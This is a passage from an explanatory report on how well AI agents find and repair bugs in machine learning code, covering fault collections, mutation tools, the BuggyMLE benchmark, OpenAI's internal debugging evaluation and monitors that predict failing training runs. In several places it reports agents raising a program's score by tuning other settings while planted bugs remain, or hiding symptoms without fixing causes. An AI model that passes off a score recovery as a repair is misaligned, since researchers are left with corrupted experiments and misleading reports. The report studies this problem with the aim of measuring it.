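Some of the mismatches change the problem entirely. In one Stack Overflow post, a digit classifier was right only 10% of the time because the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test data, probably a typo. Correcting it raised the accuracy to 95%. DeepFD's version of the fix also changes the batch size and two activation functions, replacing one with a function that doesn't suit a ten-class problem. In another post, a user had trained a model on a file about the toxicity of phenols. Without that file, DeepLocalize arranged the target values printed in the post into eight columns and used them as the whole dataset.

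The overall figure of 15.4% is a little harsh because almost half of the sample comes from SFData, which consists of wrong tensor shapes, and realistic training data hardly matters for those. Excluding SFData, 46 of the other 163 faults (28%) pass.

The audit also tested whether the faults still occur. For this step, Jahangirova and colleagues dropped the two data conditions for SFData, which left 90 faults, and ran the faulty and fixed versions 20 times each. They reproduced 49 of the 90, only 20 of them from outside SFData. In nine of the defect4ML cases, the fixed program was not significantly better than the faulty one, and in two it was worse.

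Many faults in these collections are therefore closer to hand-made mutations than to natural errors. The auditors recommend using only Stack Overflow posts that include the full code, name the dataset and have an accepted, precise fix. These bugs would be more realistic, but a language model would be more likely to know the fixes because the complete answers are public.

### Do mutants behave like real faults?

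Ahmed and colleagues tested the other assumption on 86 reproducible faults from four collections. For each fault, they made mutants of the fixed program with two tools. DeepCrime changed the data or code before training, and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, changed the model after training. They trained each fixed and faulty program five times and recorded which test inputs the fixed program got right and the faulty one got wrong. They compared the mutants with the fixed program in the same way. An input's killing probability is the share of runs in which only the fixed program gets it right.

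Here is how the comparison works for four emails, with invented numbers.

| Email | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Coupling strength is the sum of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, here 1.4 / 1.6 = 0.88. It is high because the emails that expose the mutant also expose the real fault. Behavioural similarity is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger values, here 1.4 / 3.0 = 0.47. It is lower because the real fault also causes errors on emails 3 and 4, which the mutant gets right.

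Mutants made before training resembled the real faults more closely than those made after it. They had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in their favour, and the highest median similarity for 64. But earlier studies found that changing a trained model is about 60 to 150 times faster.

Even the better mutants were only rough imitations of real faults. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Randomness in training lowers these figures somewhat, because even two sets of runs of the same faulty program wouldn't match perfectly. The imitation was worst for faults in the training data, such as duplicates and missing values.

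Jahangirova and colleagues judged that DeepCrime's operators could fully recreate 20% of the real faults in the audit, or 43% if the two collections that the tool isn't designed to handle are excluded. One reason is that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while 38% of the audited faults combined several.

Both measures compare the trained models' errors, so they don't show whether a mutation looks like something a person would write. That may matter more for an AI that searches for bugs by reading code. Planted bugs also aren't necessarily easier to find. In a study the audit cites, repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants because the mutants were in larger models trained on more data.

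### Bugs written by language models

Language models can plant bugs without a fixed list of operators. Yang and colleagues combined several methods in SWE-smith and kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail.

| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Cost per attempt | Bugs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model adds a bug to a function | 56% | 0.38 cents | 17,887 |
| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35% | 3.93 cents | 4,173 |
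| A language model undoes a past change to the software | 34% | 5.53 cents | 2,344 |
| An ordinary program makes random changes | 40% | Almost nothing | 15,641 |
| An ordinary program combines earlier bugs | 97% | Almost nothing | 10,092 |

The rewritten functions are particularly relevant to automated research because most of their failures come from mistakes the model made without being asked to introduce a bug. AI agents may make similar mistakes when they write experiment code.

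SWE-smith's check is hard to transfer to machine learning experiments. It needs tests that finish within two minutes and clearly pass or fail, and an experiment with an extra softmax would pass most such tests. SWE-smith also has a language model write a bug report for the solver, with code that reproduces the failure, so it doesn't test whether the solver can notice the bug on its own.

*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) also reports a lack of variety: general-purpose models tend to repeat familiar patterns when simply prompted for bugs. To address this, it reverses real fixes, turning each into an example of how correct code becomes faulty, and trains a bug-writing model on those examples.

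In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) dropped the tests. They tell a model that there is a certain type of bug near a randomly chosen function, whether or not there is one, and the model edits the code. The model then describes its edit and, in a second run, tries to reproduce it from the description alone. The researchers measure what share of the first edit's lines reappear in the second. They estimate that training on these examples produces equally good coding agents at a fifty-seventh of SWE-smith's cost. An unnecessary edit can still teach useful skills in training, but a debugging test needs a known right answer, and nobody has confirmed that the original code was wrong.

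### Checking a planted bug

A planted bug should change the program's behaviour by more than the normal variation between runs. DeepCrime's criterion is one way to check this. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu and colleagues instead require a bug to crash the program or lower its score by more than three standard deviations. Requiring a lower score works for most training faults, but it would reject data leakage, which raises the score. A tester can confirm a planted leak by showing that the inflated score disappears on fresh data. When testers plant flaws in an experiment plan or a paper, there may be nothing to run, so they have to rely on expert judgement.

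The text of the program shouldn't reveal where the bug is. Many of the bugs in *BuggyMLE* came with comments in which the AI agent justified its change. If the rest of the code has few comments, these could lead a solver straight to the buggy line. A leftover function name or a sudden change of style could do the same. One safeguard is to make harmless edits elsewhere in the same style, so that signs of editing don't identify the bug.

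The planted bug should also be the only fault in the program, or the tester should at least know about all the others. Otherwise, a solver that reports a real but unplanted error will be marked as raising a false alarm. DeepLocalize sometimes shortened the training or reduced the data in the faulty version, which probably added a second cause of poor results. Undoing the planted change should restore the original score, and if there are several changes, the tester should try each one alone. Neither check reveals errors already in the original program, so someone still has to review that program first.

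The solver must be able to find the bug from what it can see. In one of the faults that Ahmed and colleagues studied, both the faulty and the fixed program had perfect accuracy, so a solver that saw only the accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a fault. In another case, the classes were so unbalanced that all versions had the same accuracy and loss. Changed settings are harder to diagnose. Doubling the batch size may lower accuracy significantly, but the new value is still valid and nothing in the code shows that it was changed. A fair test would either describe the intended experiment to the solver or let it run the program often enough to discover that another value works better.

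## How well do AI agents find and repair bugs in ML code?

In *BuggyMLE* (Wu et al., November 2026), the strongest model repaired a single planted bug in 21 of 22 machine learning programs. When the same programs contained ten bugs each, it fully repaired only 3 of them. It still fixed about four in five of the individual bugs, and most of the programs scored about as well as they had before the bugs were planted. These results differ because of how the test counts a repair.

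### How *BuggyMLE* works

The test uses 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Wu and colleagues built a working program with several files for each competition. Four components then plant bugs in it and grade the repairs.

The injector is an AI agent that explores the program and adds bugs wherever they seem plausible. It has a quota of files and lines to alter but, unlike most mutation testing tools, no fixed list of changes. If the altered program still scores about as well as before, the injector gets the result back and tries again, up to five times.

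To identify which edits are harmful, the oracle undoes the edits in turn until the score returns to normal, then applies each one alone to the clean program and measures the effect. Of the first 364 edits, 94 were decoys, meaning they left the test score unchanged. Wu and colleagues removed almost all of the decoys from the final tasks and don't grade the few that remain, so a solver doesn't lose credit for leaving them in place.

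The solver is the agent under test. It can run any command and edit any file, but it never sees the clean program or a list of the bugs. It gets a description of the competition and the clean program's score.

The evaluator runs the repaired program and counts a full repair only if three conditions hold:

1. The program reaches at least 99% of the clean program's score.
2. It still runs the files that contained the bugs, so the solver can't simply write a new program around them.
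3. An LLM judge with a record of every planted bug finds that the solver has properly fixed each one, and hasn't just hidden its symptoms.

Wu and colleagues made the versions with ten, five and one bugs by removing bugs from the same programs. For the hardest level, they doubled the size of the programs and planted 23 to 60 bugs in each, about 49 on average. Each level has 22 tasks, and each model attempted each task once.

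| Bugs per program | Opus 5.5: full repairs | Opus 5.5: bugs fixed | Opus 5.5: score recovered | Sonnet 5.5: full repairs | Sonnet 5.5: bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 27.3% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 80.9% | 92.2% | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| About 50 | 9.1% | 54.9% | 77.8% | 0% | 86.3% |

Each level has 22 tasks, so one task changes the score by 4.5 percentage points. At ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 3 tasks (13.6%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired 7, but this is weak evidence that it is the better debugger. Opus's drop from 21 full repairs to 3 is far too large to be chance.

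These scores may soon be out of date because AI agents are improving fast. On the single-bug tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) repaired 6 of 22 programs, Sonnet 5 (June) repaired 14 and Sonnet 5.5 (September) repaired 20. The scores may also understate what models could do at the time, because Wu and colleagues ran the Claude models with extended thinking switched off and tested no OpenAI model.

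### All or nothing

Suppose an agent fixes each bug with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then fixes all *n* bugs in a program with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten bugs, a full repair rate of 13.6% corresponds to

*p* = 0.136^(1/10) ≈ 0.82.

The measured figure is very close to this. At that level, Opus 5.5 fixed 178 of the 220 bugs (80.9%), so an agent can miss only about one bug in five and still fail about six tasks in seven.

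This multiplication explains only part of the fall from 95.5%. If Opus 5.5 had kept fixing 95.5% of the bugs, it would have fully repaired about 63% of the ten-bug programs. It therefore also seems to fix each bug less reliably when a program has more of them, although 22 single bugs are too few to be sure.

The assumption that each bug is fixed independently fails at the hardest level, where Opus 5.5 fixed about 55% of the bugs but fully repaired two programs. If each bug had an independent 55% chance of being fixed, the chance of fully repairing a program with even 23 bugs would be about one in a million. Opus 5.5 must have fixed nearly all the bugs in some programs and few in others. Sonnet 5.5 fixed 86% of the bugs but left at least one in every program.

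Opus 5.5 never reached the solver's limit of 80 turns, each of which can include several commands, so running out of time does not explain the bugs it left behind. It ended all 22 of its ten-bug runs itself, as well as 20 of the 22 at the hardest level. When there is only one bug, the low score gives the agent a reason to keep looking until it finds it, but with ten, the score can return to normal while some bugs remain, which leaves the agent little reason to continue.

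### Why the score recovers when bugs remain

On programs with ten bugs, Opus 5.5 had an average recovery of 92.2%. Recovery is the repaired program's score divided by the clean program's score, so it can be high even when little of the damage has been undone. If a bug lowers the accuracy of the email classifier in the worked example from 91% to 80%, recovery is already 88% before any repair. In one ten-bug task, a small model called Qwen3.5-9B fixed none of the bugs and still had a recovery of 60%.

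Agents can also make up for a bug by improving something else in the program. The clean programs rank near the middle of the Kaggle leaderboards on average, so a strong model can find ways to improve them. With ten bugs per program, Opus 5.5 brought 14 of the 22 programs to at least 99% of the clean score, but it fully repaired only 3 of those. Ten of its programs ranked above the clean versions.

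Raising the score without fixing the bug would be a good result in a competition, but in research it may be worse than no repair. Suppose an agent debugs the email experiment, overlooks the misspelt column name that blanks every subject line, and raises accuracy to the expected 91% by choosing better training settings. The experiment still hasn't tested the subject line, and the disappointing score that might have led someone to the bug is gone. The better settings also confound the comparison if the baseline doesn't use them.

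On a larger set of 190 programs, each with about ten altered blocks of code, Wu and colleagues also found that the success rate depended heavily on how success was defined. Claude Opus 5, an older model, restored the score in 69% of its runs, but it both restored the score and repaired the bugs in only 53%. When 96% of the clean score was enough to count as restoring it, these rates rose to 98% and 78%.

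### Bugs that the validation score doesn't show

A solver can measure its progress on the validation set, but its final grade comes from test data it can't see. Some of the planted bugs affect only the test predictions. In one program, the label numbers in the final output are off by one, so the test score drops to 0.017 while the validation score stays at 0.953.

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu and colleagues call a bug "silent" if it doesn't lower the validation score and "visible" if it does. "Silent" usually describes any bug that doesn't crash the program, which includes practically all the harmful bugs at the three easier levels. All ten models that the team examined bug by bug fixed the bugs that lower the score more often than those that don't.

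A program for detecting insults had a single bug, which added random noise to the final predictions but didn't affect the validation score. Qwen3.5-9B found that the validation score was 0.804, slightly below the expected 0.809. It treated the gap as the fault and spent its effort adjusting a text-processing setting, without ever opening the file that contained the bug. After training on *BuggyMLE* tasks, the same model checked how the program wrote its predictions, found the noise and finished in 12 turns.

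Bugs that look like honest mistakes are harder too. Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate each bug from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (a natural oversight). A human expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real code. One bug rated 5 is in a program that recognises dog breeds. A network needs to be in training mode while it learns and evaluation mode while it is tested, but the program switches to training mode only once, before the first pass through the data. After the first validation check, the network stays in evaluation mode, so part of it stops updating for 44 of the 45 passes.

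Wu and colleagues checked which of the planted lines were still in the code and found that Claude Sonnet 5 had completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism, compared with 27% to 28% of the others. All ten models had the most trouble with the most realistic bugs. Some of these are settings that would be reasonable on another dataset, such as discarding a large share of the negative examples. Natural errors are more likely to resemble these bugs than the obvious sabotage, so the overall fix rates somewhat overstate how well the models would do in real work.

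### The advantage of knowing the right score

An agent's most useful clue is the score the program should get without bugs. Wu and colleagues followed their trained version of Qwen3.5-9B as it debugged a program that predicts who wrote a horror story. The program contained ten bugs. The agent read every file, listed possible bugs and fixed seven in a single turn. The program's error was then 0.4289, above the expected 0.4156, so the agent reasoned that more bugs were likely, kept looking and found the other three.

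Without the expected score, 0.4289 might have looked like a good result. A new experiment has no expected score, and *BuggyMLE* doesn't measure whether an agent would notice a bug without one.

It doesn't measure false alarms either. Every program contains at least one bug, and an unnecessary edit carries no penalty as long as the score recovers. In the insult detector, the trained agent also changed code that had nothing wrong with it and still got full credit.

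The training raised the share of bugs that Qwen3.5-9B fixed in the ten-bug programs from 15% to 80.9%, the same as Opus 5.5. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of bugs the injector tends to plant. But the model also improved from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite, which tests models on issues in ordinary software, so it learned something more general too. In the harder stages of training, half of the reward depended on the score and half on the share of bugs fixed, so fixing more bugs still earned reward after the score recovered.

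### Bugs that took researchers days to fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which tests models on 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The evaluation also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a faulty training environment, without a hint about what to look for. These tasks come closest to testing whether a model notices a problem on its own.

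OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had improved on GPT-5.5. Astra's score was still below OpenAI's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level in the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI's written account does not give the threshold or Sol's score.

The set has only 41 bugs, so the uncertainty range is again wide, from roughly 63% to 88%. Because the set is private, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading. Like the public bug collections, it leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. It also leaves out bugs that researchers gave up on, so the human score is 100% by construction.

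The evaluation replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an earlier test for the same purpose. OpenAI dropped that test after a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. If 8 of a test's 20 problems were impossible, for example because a necessary file was missing, a perfect model would score 60%, and a model that solved a quarter of the possible problems would score 15%. Someone who didn't know about the impossible problems would think the second model's success rate was 15% rather than 25%. Because a low score can result from a faulty test as well as a weak model, checking the test becomes more important as scores fall.

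In *BuggyMLE*, undoing all the planted bugs at the three easier levels brings every program back to within 0.007% of its clean score, so a complete repair exists. This doesn't guarantee that an agent could find the repair from the information it has.

### Smaller tests

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, ten tasks in which a training program runs normally but produces worse results than it should. An AI agent built the benchmark under human direction, drawing on faults from the histories of PyTorch, other widely used frameworks and several small research projects. The solver writes a patch and gets credit if it restores the program's performance. This criterion is reasonable because each program has only one fault, and in the single-bug tasks of *BuggyMLE*, restoring the score was equivalent to fixing the bug.

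Li and colleagues run a reference solution before any solver attempts a task, and it must score at least 0.9 out of 1. This guards against impossible problems like those in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. An AI judge raised the opposite concern about two debugging tasks, objecting that they were well-known mistakes the solvers had probably memorised. In one, the program never cleared the gradients between training steps, so each step reused the old ones. One solver had perfect scores on these tasks, which shows little about whether it could diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

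Wu and colleagues also mention two debugging tests from 2025. DSDBench covers data science code with several errors at once or errors whose effects appear far from their cause. MLDebugging covers programs that combine several software libraries. People had to write or check the tasks in both by hand, which limits their number and makes it hard to raise the difficulty as models improve.

### Debugging inside OpenAI

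Records of everyday work are another kind of evidence. In its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI says its researchers have used agents notably more since January for technical help and for monitoring runs. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and as far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

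This suggests that researchers find the agents' help good enough to stop asking colleagues, but it doesn't show that the help is correct. A researcher will notice if a crashed program still doesn't run, but may not notice if an agent has removed a symptom without fixing the cause. The company says agents excel at troubleshooting research infrastructure, where many faults are obvious.

Over the six months before the report, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded uncertain cases.

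In November, OpenAI published a second report, which focused on where the agents still perform unevenly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Estimated success was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

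The 79% does not measure how often agents detect faults, because it combines healthy and faulty runs. If 90 of 100 training runs are healthy, an agent that reports every run as healthy is right 90 times but detects none of the 10 faulty runs. Reporting results separately for faulty runs would make the estimate more informative about debugging.

### Putting the scores side by side

| Measurement | Agent | What counts as success | Rate |
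|---|---|---|---|
| *BuggyMLE*, one bug | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fixing the bug and restoring the score | 95.5% |
| *BuggyMLE*, ten bugs, counted singly | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fixing a bug | 80.9% |
| OpenAI's debugging evaluation | GPT-6 Astra | Solving a bug that took researchers hours to days | 78.05% |
| OpenAI, tasks of two to four hours | Various agents | Completing the task without human intervention | 46% |
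| *BuggyMLE*, ten bugs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fixing all ten and restoring the score | 13.6% |
| *BuggyMLE*, about 50 bugs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fixing all of them and restoring the score | 9.1% |

Much of the range in scores disappears when results are counted per bug. Opus 5.5 at ten bugs and Astra on OpenAI's natural errors both score about 80%. The close match is partly luck, because the models, bugs and working conditions differ. OpenAI's bugs were probably harder to find, while *BuggyMLE* had tighter limits and no extended thinking. Neither test supports concluding from the 9.1% that current agents can hardly debug ML code, or from the 95.5% that they have mastered it.

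For a researcher who already suspects a bug and will check the proposed fix, the relevant figure is the rate per bug, and at about 80% the agent is well worth asking first. If the agent works unsupervised, the relevant figure is how often it leaves the experiment free of any bug that could change the conclusion. When an experiment contains two such bugs and the agent fixes each with a probability of 81%, it will fix both about 65% of the time. That estimate assumes the agent knows there is something to look for. In *BuggyMLE* the agent can tell this from the expected score, but in a real experiment it would have to infer it from the training run.

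## Can AI tell from loss curves and logs why training failed?

An agent that debugs a new experiment has no correct final score to aim for, but it has the training log. The log usually holds the loss every few steps, the validation score after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and any error messages. Researchers plot the losses and scores to see whether training is working, and sometimes to find out why it isn't.

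### Reading a loss curve

The starting value is the easiest part of the curve to check. As in the ten-class softmax example, the loss should start at the value for guessing evenly, which is ln *K* for *K* classes, or 0.69 for the two classes in the email experiment. If half the emails are complaints, 0.69 is also the best loss a model can reach without using the emails. If only 10% are complaints, a model that always gives "complaint" a probability of 10% has a loss of 0.33. The curve can then fall from 0.69 to 0.33 even if a bug blanks every email.

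Later parts of the curve are harder to interpret, because each shape has several possible causes.

| Shape of the curve | Possible causes | A cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Starts far above ln *K* | The initial weights are too large, or the program adds up the loss over a batch instead of averaging it | Halve the batch size. A summed loss halves and an averaged one hardly changes |
| Plateau near ln *K* | The weights aren't updating, or the labels belong to other inputs | Train on a few examples. A working program can memorise even wrong labels |
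| Spike: jumps, then recovers | An unusual batch, or an oversized training step | Go back to the last saved copy of the model and change the order of the batches |
| Divergence: rises and stays high | The learning rate is too high, or numbers overflow a 16-bit format | Repeat the same steps with 32-bit numbers |
| Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Overfitting (the model memorises its examples), or a bug in the validation code | Run the validation code on training examples. If the loss is high there too, suspect the code |
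| Suspiciously good from early on | The task is easy, or the answer is in the input | Score the model on newly collected examples |

A plateau at the start can also be harmless, since many programs raise the learning rate gradually from near zero. Training on more data is another way to test for overfitting, though it takes more resources. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trained the same large image model on a smaller and a larger set of captioned pictures. On the smaller set, the training loss kept falling, but validation accuracy stalled or dropped after 20 epochs. On the larger set, both kept improving.

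### When does a jump count as a spike?

*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a language model with 70 billion parameters, gives a formal definition. For each step *t*, it takes the median *m*ₜ of the losses over roughly the latest 1% of the training run. It also takes the median absolute deviation, MADₜ, which is the median distance between the losses in that window and their own rolling medians. The loss *y*ₜ then has the score

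*z*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ),

and a step is a spike if *z*ₜ is above 5. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the fluctuations follow a bell curve. If the median is 2.00 and the MAD is 0.01, any loss above about 2.074 is a spike. Medians are useful here because a few huge losses would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and so hide the next spike.

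The definition identifies spikes but not their causes. One possible cause is the training method Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a language model whose loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, this average had shrunk in parts of the model, which makes the steps larger. Lowering Adam's β₂ setting, which makes the average react faster to new gradients, made spikes rarer.

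Data can also look like the cause of a loss spike. In the fast spikes examined in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), a small number of tokens (pieces of text) had losses above 100 and accounted for most of the jump. Skipping such tokens removed the spikes, but the model then converged less well, and the tokens followed no pattern that a filter could use. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. It recommends skipping the update, putting the data back at a random later point and, if the spike persists, lowering the learning rate. Reusing the data also serves as a test, because data that causes no spike the second time was not the whole cause of the first.

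Many spikes need no diagnosis. The K2-V2 team let training continue after narrow spikes and went back to an earlier copy of the model only after wide spikes, which sometimes harmed the model's later performance on other tasks. Nearly all of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40% of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same definition of a spike to a newer group of models and reports that only 52% of the spikes in the comparable 32-billion-parameter model came that early. That model kept its learning rate at the peak throughout, while K2-V2's declined, which may explain the difference. A late spike could therefore be a warning sign in one run and normal in another.

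### What a falling loss doesn't show

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Numbat*, describe a training run that failed without crashing, while its loss kept falling. They were using a machine learning framework they had written themselves to train a model that finds objects in photographs. The validation score stayed at about a fifth of its target for 43 epochs, or a day and a half of computing, before anyone noticed.

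They attributed the failure to a combination of small differences from the established program they were reproducing, and eventually found ten. Three of them interacted. The initial weights were spread 2.45 times too widely, and one component did its arithmetic in 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, so the gradients overflowed. After each overflow, the program reduced a scaling factor that keeps small gradients from being rounded to zero. An overflow on any of the three processors reduced the factor on all of them, until it fell towards zero and learning stopped. A comparison run in 32-bit recovered within seven steps, which made the problem harder to find.

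Another of the ten faults was in the validation code, which gave scores that were noisy and too low. Someone who trusted those scores could have spent days trying to fix a model that was improving.

Tran and Dang ran the established program on the same computer for 30 epochs and used its validation scores as a reference. Every ten minutes, a monitoring program compared the new run with this reference and could stop the run if its score fell more than 20% below it. The final model scored 0.4956, compared with the published 0.502. But a reference shows only that something is wrong, not what caused it. Four different faults all produced scores slightly below the reference from the first epoch. An earlier reference, which the team had recorded with different data settings, also caused a false alarm.

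The starting loss can reveal a fault that the rest of the curve doesn't. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices when it loaded a language model. The matrices were square, so the program raised no error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens would have given a loss of about 12.2 (ln 200,000). The loss then fell, and the run passed a stability check that did not include the value of the loss.

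### From fixed rules to trained classifiers

Early diagnostic tools applied fixed rules to the log. AutoTrainer (2021) looks for five training problems, such as gradients that shrink almost to nothing, and tries to repair them. DeepFD (2022) instead uses classifiers trained on records of runs with known faults to name the type of fault in a new run. TrainCheck (2025) infers rules from high-quality training programs and checks whether a new run breaks them. For example, a rule might require copies of a model on different processors to have identical weights.

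*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier trained to diagnose faults also works on new programs. The data came from 5,542 runs of 38 real programs, each run with a mutation. The classifier received the average and trend of each logged number over the first five epochs and chose among four types of fault. Jahan scored it by balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy across the four types, so guessing scores 25%.

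The classifier scored 46.9% when runs of the same program could appear in both the training and test data. When Jahan kept all runs of the tested programs out of training, it scored 27.9% (95% confidence interval: 23.2% to 31.9%), so it may have been no better than guessing on new programs.

Four controls suggest that the classifier had learned to recognise the programs:

- From the same numbers, a classifier could tell which of the 38 programs a run came from 62% of the time, against 2.6% by chance.
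- Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed any real link between a run and its label. On a version of the task with six fault types, accuracy on familiar programs fell only from 47% to 41%, where chance is 17%.
- Rescaling the numbers separately for each program lowered accuracy on familiar programs from 47% to 33% on the six-type task. Accuracy on new programs was already near chance and hardly changed.
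- A statistical comparison of the logs found large differences between most pairs of programs.

The shuffled labels are the most informative of these. If most of a program's runs have a wrong loss function, a classifier that identifies the program can usually be right by predicting "loss function", without detecting the fault.

The gap between scores on familiar and new programs was larger for more powerful classifiers. With the classifiers their developers had chosen, DeepFD and a newer tool called DEFault scored above 65% on familiar programs and about 32% on new ones. AutoTrainer's rules raised an alarm on 94% of the runs, but they did so for every type of fault, so the alarms didn't identify the type. All the runs contained mutations, so the results might differ for natural errors.

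Detecting that a run has blown up is much easier than identifying the cause. The loss passed one million in 219 runs, and in 211 of them it did so in the first epoch. Using only the first epoch's log, a classifier ranked an unstable run from a new program above a stable one about 92% of the time, or 98% with extra measurements of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. But a rule that stopped runs with extreme values of such measurements caught 68% of the unstable runs in programs it had already seen and only 6% in new ones, with no false alarms in either case.

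### Forecasting the rest of a run

Language models might do better on unfamiliar programs because they have read about many kinds of training. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what these models can infer from the beginning of a run. A model received the first 20% of a curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of the code, then predicted the curve at eight later points. The test has 682 real runs from pretraining (a language model's initial training), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training with rewards for a model's outputs).

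Their skill score compares a forecast's average error with that of the simplest alternative, repeating the last value seen. If repeating the last value is off by 0.50 on average and the forecast is off by 0.17, the skill is 1 − 0.17/0.50 = 0.66. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one only as accurate as repeating the last value scores 0.

| Runs | Best language model | LC-PFN, the best curve-fitting program |
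|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, a language model is only slightly better at diagnosing failures than a program that is given just the curve. Its advantage is larger on noisy reward curves, where about a third of Claude Opus 5's lead came from the description and code. All methods did worse on the public runs, mainly because their logs were sparse and noisy.

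Information about similar runs helped more than access to tools. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Letting the models work as agents with Python and file access changed their skill by at most 0.11, even with a literature search.

### Predicting which runs will fail

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. Failures included lasting jumps in the loss, collapsing rewards and invalid numbers. The monitors were given a stretch of log that ended before the failure. When the gap was 2% of the planned run, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73% of the time. Boosted trees, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, did so 72% of the time using statistics about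 the curve. When the gap was 10%, the figures were 61% for Opus 5, 67% for Sol and 65% for the trees.

In a more realistic version of the test, the monitor checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues used runs from other sources to set each monitor's threshold, aiming for one false alarm per five healthy runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Typical warning, as a share of the planned run | Computing saved per failed run | Computing lost per healthy run |
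|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 6% | 4% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 16% |
| Gradient-size rule | 30% | 17% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 9% | 7% | 15% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 60% | 20% | 17% |

The trees caught more failures than Sol, but the difference is within the margin of error. They also raised alarms much earlier. The language models did no better than simple statistics, despite having more information. Adding the models' failure estimates to those statistics made no clear difference.

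Another rule, which raises an alarm when the KL divergence gets too high, caught 51% of the failures. In reinforcement learning, KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. Zhao and colleagues treat this rule separately. A KL criterion had also defined 38 of the 100 failed runs as failures, so the rule relied on the same quantity as those labels, and its score is not comparable with the other rules' scores.

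None of these monitors should stop runs automatically at this threshold. On the 300 runs, the boosted trees would save the equivalent of 20 full runs by stopping failures early, but lose about 34 by stopping healthy ones. About half of their alarms would be correct with a third of the runs failing, but fewer than one in ten would be if only 5% failed. An alarm could still be a good reason for someone to look at the run.

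It is unclear whether the monitors or the logs are the main limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the data, gradients and model outputs, which a researcher would inspect next, may give better warnings. They didn't test the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Can language models name the cause?

No public benchmark seems to give language models the curves and logs of failed ML runs, without the code, and grade the causes they name. Testing whether a model can predict that a run will fail doesn't show whether it can explain why. In *BuggyMLE*, the agent can read the code, so a correct repair doesn't show that it understood the curve. OpenAI's 79% estimate for monitoring runs doesn't measure diagnosis either.

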